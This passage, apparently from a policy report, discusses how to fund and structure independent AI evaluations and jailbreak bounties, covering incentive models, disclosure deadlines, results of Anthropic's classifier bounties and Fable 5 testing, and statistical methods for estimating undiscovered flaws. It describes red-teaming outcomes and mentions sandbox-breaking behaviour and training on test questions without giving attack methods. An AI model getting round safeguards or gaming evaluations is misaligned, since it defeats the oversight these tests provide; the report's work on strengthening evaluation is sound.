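Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The study is still a good reason to doubt that professional standards alone will keep AI evaluators honest, because many of Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they had standards to follow and risked losing their licences.

Re-checks are the easiest part to copy. A second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available. This would work well for measurements, such as how often an attack succeeds, but less well for judgements, such as whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, because two careful experts can disagree. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with the second expert might just encourage conventional opinions.

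Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed. But few organisations can test an AI model's knowledge of pathogens, so a developer could often guess which one it would get. A sponsor could instead let the developer choose the main evaluator and assign only the re-checks at random.

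Gujarat's regulator could act on honest reports by closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. An accurate evaluation of an AI model will change less if nobody outside the company can act on it.

### Paying evaluators who find nothing

Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus for accuracy, whether or not they found a violation. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why paying only for violations could fail. It considers a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets.

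The government could pay these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Alternatively, it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second method a vigilant incentive.

In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. Companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Suppose careful testing costs $1 million and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless testing costs nothing and catches nobody. The government pays $1.2 million. These are the model's own values, converted to dollars, and they give a regulator the following average profits:

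| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −$1,000,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Always unsafe | −$280,000 | $0 | −$568,000 | $0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −$1,000,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |

Bova and colleagues prefer vigilant incentives because of the result in the last row. Under a bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the $1 million it spent on testing. It would do better to stop testing, but then the companies would become unsafe again. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Under a vigilant incentive, the careful regulator makes a profit and the careless one loses its payment.

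Vigilant incentives have weaknesses too. If companies are always safe, careless regulators earn the most because there is no unsafe behaviour for them to miss. In the simulations, some regulators therefore become complacent, which lets unsafe behaviour return.

The model also assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only half of them, a careless regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the government would have to pay more than $2 million to make careful testing worthwhile. If it discovered one in ten, it would have to pay more than $10 million. Bova and colleagues found that high payments can also lead to overregulation, where regulators slow companies down even when the risks are low.

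In public AI bounties, unlike the bounties in this model, many people search at once and nobody is responsible for a particular company. The argument applies better to an evaluator who works with one developer for years. If the developer fixes weaknesses beforehand because it expects a thorough test, the evaluator will find little but should still earn a living.

A sponsor could pay such an evaluator a regular fee but hold back 20% for six months. The evaluator would lose that money if someone else found a flaw that the agreed tests should have caught. A completely new kind of attack shouldn't count, because few evaluators would accept that risk. The evaluator would have a reason to dispute other people's findings, so someone else would have to decide whether it had missed anything.

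### Where else the money could come from

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would have exceeded METR's 2025 budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

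Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, provide the fund's first money. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would give the developers influence over its early rules. A company that disliked a report could also stop contributing. Multi-year commitments would reduce that risk, and a compulsory levy would mostly remove it.

METR raised about $71 million in donation commitments in the six months to August 2026, almost nine times its 2025 budget, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models, so donations solve only part of the problem, and donors can change their priorities.

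Insurers are another possible source of funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that they have a strong financial reason to want accurate assessments, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses its policies cover, so it has much less reason to pay for tests of a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy limit.

Where developers pay evaluators, a limit on income from any one client would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. For now, the limit probably needs to be higher, or evaluators could earn some of their income from other work.

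The report recommends no particular payment model because there is so little evidence about which one works best. A foundation could help by trying a small version of the Gujarat system, with a few developers and a common fund.

### Who should settle disputes

Developers need a chance to correct mistakes before an evaluator publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting them respond to draft findings at set points and recording what they say. An arbitrator would settle any remaining disagreements, including those over what to redact.

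A bounty could use a similar process for disputes about whether a finding qualifies or how severe it is. The developer would deposit the reward money with a third party before the bounty opened. If a tester appealed, an expert from a list agreed in advance would review the evidence and receive the same fee whatever the verdict. Ten appeals at five hours each would cost $5,000 at $100 an hour, which most schemes with large rewards could afford.

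METR found a partial solution to disputes about redaction in its 2026 project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company could still have withheld the most damaging evidence, so the public needs to know whether the missing material would change the conclusions.

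### What developers have good reason to keep secret

Keeping test questions and working jailbreaks secret protects the tests and limits the spread of weapons advice. Publishing details of an unfixed software flaw could also help someone break into a computer.

Developers may also want to hide how their safeguards work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) explains that publishing some safety research would show attackers what they have to overcome. Publishing other work might help competitors or foreign governments, because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable.

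Protecting the public is a better reason for secrecy than protecting a company from competitors, and neither justifies hiding that a serious flaw exists.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material. It first checks the material against a set of requests that models should refuse, or consults outside experts. It states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not results that make them look bad.

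### Setting a deadline for publication

Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it, but AI has no equally settled practice. The people who receive reports told the *FLARE-AI* researchers that they need to know whether a finder has published a flaw or is about to, because it affects how urgently they must act. Of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared, only those of Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, asked for this information.

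A fixed deadline limits how long a developer can keep a finding quiet, but publishing a method before the developer has fixed the flaw could do real harm. A sponsor could therefore set different deadlines for different information:

| Information | When the finder may publish it |
|---|---|
| The type of flaw, its severity and the reward | 30 days after reporting it |
| A method with limited potential for harm | After the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first |
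| A method that could help cause mass casualties | After the fix, if an independent expert agrees |
| Dangerous answers and private test questions | Never |

If the developer still hasn't fixed a highly dangerous flaw after 90 days, the finder could say so publicly without revealing the method. The 90 days should start when the developer receives the report, because a slow developer could delay publication indefinitely if they started only when staff confirmed the flaw. The developer should also need an outsider's approval for any extension.

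### Telling other developers

*FLARE-AI* notes that someone who finds a problem usually has to tell each affected developer separately, although eight of the 12 reporting systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. Only three let people report anonymously.

The FLARE-AI project, which builds on work that Longpre and colleagues published in 2025, has created a system to make reports easier to share. A finder fills in one form and names the affected models. The software suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should receive the report, then sends it to those the finder selects. By default it doesn't store the reports, so there is no central collection for an attacker to steal.

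*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to reports on particular subjects. For example, Meta might receive every report that mentions Llama 3.3, and a government agency might receive those about cybersecurity.

Sharing also makes evaluators more independent, because one developer can't easily bury a report that several organisations have. But each recipient could also leak it. If 20 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. A finder with a dangerous biological jailbreak should therefore tell only the affected developers and perhaps one government body. Bounty rules need to explicitly permit this.

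### Evaluators' own rules

METR, SecureBio, RAND and several other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, their payment should not depend on the results, and they should choose their own methods.

The standard allows developers to pay evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies. METR is stricter and refuses company money, but few evaluators could afford to do the same without large donations.

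A bounty seems to break the rule on payment, because the tester earns money only for finding a flaw. This gives testers a reason to exaggerate problems but not to hide them, and the developer can check their claims by repeating the attack. The rule makes most sense for evaluators who decide whether a model is safe, since a developer has little reason to question a favourable verdict.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack privacy from the developer. A company that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its tests and gives them only overall scores. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks for cheating by comparing models' results on those tasks with their results on the rest.

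### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, but the developer still hires the auditor. The state could reduce this conflict of interest by adding random re-checks, without having to choose every auditor.

The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluators but leaves companies to find them. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself. Draft rules for those evaluations would give the Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it, along with every level of access the company gives its own employees. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called this a meaningful step towards rigorous evaluation and said it would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access.

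An evaluator with a legal right to that access would have much less reason to please a developer. These rules do not give private evaluators that right, so most will still depend on developers for access.

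## What few or no findings show

A bounty can close with no valid findings because the system is robust or because the testers missed its flaws. To judge which is more likely, the sponsor has to estimate the testers' chance of finding a flaw if there was one.

### How far silence should change an estimate

Suppose 20 people test a model's safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw if it exists. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. If the sponsor thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such a flaw, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

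chance the flaw exists = (prior × miss) / (prior × miss + 1 − prior)

Here the prior is the sponsor's starting estimate of the chance of a flaw, and miss is the chance that everyone overlooks a real one. When no one reports a flaw, the chance that there is one is still about 26%, roughly half the starting estimate. Getting it below 5% would take 58 such testers.

This assumes that all 20 people try and that they work independently. The estimate falls much less if some never start or if several use the same method and so succeed or fail together.

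| What the 20 testers did | Chance that all miss a real flaw | Chance of a flaw after no findings |
|---|---|---|
| Each used a different method | 36% | 26% |
| Only nine made an attempt | 63% | 39% |
| Four groups of five each shared a method | 81% | 45% |
| All used the same method | 95% | 49% |

Testers can also share a gap in their knowledge. Suppose only a biologist would notice half the possible flaws, and none of the 20 testers is a biologist. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding any other flaw, the average chance of finding a flaw is still 5%, but finding nothing lowers the sponsor's estimate only to 36%. Inviting thousands more people with the same background would never bring it below 33%.

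A 50% starting estimate of the chance of a flaw may also be too low for current models. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A sponsor who starts at 90% should still see a 76% chance of a flaw after 20 independent testers find nothing.

### Anthropic's invited bounty and open challenge

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with both an invited group and the general public. These filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material on forbidden subjects.

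Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants for its invited bounty in 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counted only 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. The open challenge followed in February 2025.

| | Invited bounty | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Testers counted | 183 | 339 |
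| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers passed | Automatic grading throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The number of hours testers worked on the invited bounty is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs, which they adjusted using testers' own reports. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the testers may have overstated how long they worked.

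The invited testers did find weaknesses. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten questions they got the model to answer with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report met the standard on more than five.

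One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system, which let some text through after a filter had flagged it, and they did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable in a study of the filters, but a bounty on a finished product should treat it as a serious finding, because attackers can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

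The choice of questions also affected the result. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A sponsor could almost guarantee a finding of "no universal jailbreaks" by including one question that is nearly impossible to get answered.

In the open challenge, 13,960 people tried the system, but Anthropic counted only those who passed at least one question. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline one, and the other two had jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's criteria for being universal. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had beaten it.

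Prize money may have helped people get past the filters. Anthropic offered none at first, then on the third day announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid all four people who passed every level. But participants also had more time to learn how the filters worked, so the timing does not prove that the prizes helped.

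Grading errors can also hide a success, and even a low error rate matters when so few people come close to passing. Anthropic found that its automatic grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and that 0.26% would have had a different result on a second run. It therefore regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

The two tests don't establish that an open crowd finds what invited testers miss, because the tested versions differed. The 2024 prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. By the time of the open challenge, Anthropic had developed filters that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

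The difference in results could also be due to luck. If a flaw takes T hours to find on average and people search for H hours, then:

chance of finding nothing = e^(−H / T)

The crowd found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which suggests an average of very roughly 3,700 hours per find. At the same rate, the invited testers would have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence that the crowd was better or that the later system was easier to beat.

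### Fable 5 before and after release

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. But those hours seem to have come mainly from a public contest on another model. In the system card, Anthropic said that participants in Gray Swan's Arena had attacked Claude Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks.

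A smaller, private contest targeted Fable 5. Participants made 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Because the challenge was so hard, Anthropic then continued the contest with hourly pay to keep people engaged.

Anthropic acknowledged several limits of these contests. Participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters blocked them. Identity checks and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. Real attackers might face none of these restrictions, although they would have to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

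A thousand hours of testing without a success is good evidence against easy universal jailbreaks. If finding one took 300 hours on average, the chance of nobody finding one in that time would be only 4%. But if it took 3,700 hours, the rough estimate from the open challenge, the chance would be 76%. The comparison is imperfect because testers in 2026 had better tools and a different task.

Hired experts made faster progress than the crowd. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

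Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite the new safeguards, after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version. A third company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. The bounty results alone would not have shown the progress that the first two companies made.

Within days of Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed a jailbreak and posted screenshots of what seemed to be forbidden answers. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company found that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic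 Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

While US export controls kept Fable 5 offline, 0DIN, which runs its own AI bug bounty, announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing by all parties, though someone probably would eventually. On 30 June, Anthropic still did not know of any universal jailbreak.

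These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a model can have many narrow jailbreaks and no known universal one. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes an automated test of 7,826 harmful requests, in which three AI models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that more weaknesses remained than the overall figures suggested.

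Anthropic's definition is sensible for deciding which jailbreaks are most dangerous. It also makes it easier to report that nobody has found a jailbreak that meets it, a result Anthropic has an interest in. A sponsor could avoid much of this dispute by fixing its definitions before testing begins and publishing separate counts for universal, narrow and partial successes.

### What later system cards report

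By September 2026, Anthropic was summarising its results by a different standard. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. In the company's example, a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. This claim is weaker than the one Anthropic made in June, because a universal jailbreak that only one expert knew might not count as critical.

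The system card also includes results from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible narrow ones. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allowed. Four had led to a working exploit, each with the help of a less capable model.

Anthropic expected that less capable models could have produced similar results on their own. Testing those models would have been more convincing, especially since Anthropic was judging findings about its own product. Still, Anthropic published the 11 reports and its reasons for discounting them, which gave readers far more information than a count of zero would have.

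Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, neither from the half that Gray Swan had classed as clearly harmful. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon.

Each of these results applies to only one version of the safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2 that November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were as robust as before. Both can be true if the old filters were mostly blocking harmless requests, but tests that found little or nothing in an earlier version cannot confirm it. After a change like this, a sponsor has to rerun the old attacks and pay people to look for new ones.

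### What a sponsor should publish

The number of findings means little unless readers also know how hard people looked. These measures would help them compare one round of testing with the next:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per hour | Divide different valid findings by hours of testing | Testers may misreport their hours |
| Valid findings per dollar | Divide them by rewards, checking and staff costs | Unpaid work makes a scheme look cheap |
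| Time to first finding | Add up everyone's hours until the first valid finding | One lucky tester can change it greatly |
| Overlap between teams | Count the flaws that more than one team found | Teams with similar methods overlap more |
| Share fixed | Retest each finding and close variations of it after the repair | It leaves out flaws that nobody has found |

Results can change considerably depending on whose hours are counted. In the open challenge, the 339 counted participants passed all eight questions once for every 925 hours of work. If Anthropic had counted everyone who tried the system, the figure would have been at least 2,500 hours. The counted participants earned about $15 an hour in rewards, compared with about $20 in the invited bounty, so both tests relied on a lot of low-paid or unpaid work.

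Fewer findings are evidence of progress only if the amount of testing stays about the same. If testers find 12 flaws in 600 hours one year and six in 300 hours the next, the system is no harder to break. Finding six in 600 hours the second year would be encouraging, provided the sponsor had not narrowed its rules or lost its best testers.

Time to first finding is especially useful when testers nearly always succeed eventually. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Every system still failed, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden this 42-fold increase. If nobody succeeds, the sponsor should report the time to first finding as, say, "more than 1,000 hours", so that readers don't mistake the result for proof that the system is unbreakable.

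These times can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A sponsor should therefore report the date of each test and the tools it allowed.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two teams' findings can help a sponsor estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

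Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a system and another finds 10, and four of these are the same. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it found a third of all the flaws, and that third was 10, there must be about 30:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Between them, the teams found 18 different flaws out of an estimated total of about 30, leaving about 12 undiscovered. A developer that fixed 15 of the 18 could report that it had repaired 83% of the known flaws, but it would have repaired only about half of the estimated total.

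The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The system stays the same while both teams test it.
- The teams work independently and don't share findings.
- Every flaw is about equally easy to find.
- The sponsor can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.

AI testing often breaks the third assumption. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, of which each team finds 80%, and 40 hard ones, of which each finds 5%. Each team would find about 10 flaws, and on average they would share 6.5, nearly all of them easy. The formula would then estimate a total of about 15 flaws, when there were really 50. Shared methods also increase the overlap, so the formula underestimates how many flaws remain.

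Teams with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If one tests only biology and the other only cybersecurity, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. It is also hard to decide which jailbreaks count as the same flaw. If the sponsor in the first example treated two of the four shared flaws as different, the estimate would double to 60.

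Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. With three shared flaws instead of four it would be 40, and with six it would be 20. It is therefore only a rough guide to whether more testing is worthwhile. To calculate the overlap at all, a sponsor needs to keep records of duplicate reports, even if it doesn't pay for them.

The method doesn't work for a bounty with no findings, since there is no overlap to measure. The sponsor could instead plant ten harmless weaknesses before testing starts. If the testers find eight of them but no real flaw, they would probably miss a similar real flaw about 20% of the time. A sponsor who had put the chance of such a flaw at 50% would then lower it to 17%. If the testers find only two, the estimate would fall only to 44%. The planted weaknesses have to be about as hard to find as real ones, or the sponsor will learn only that its testers can find easy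 flaws.
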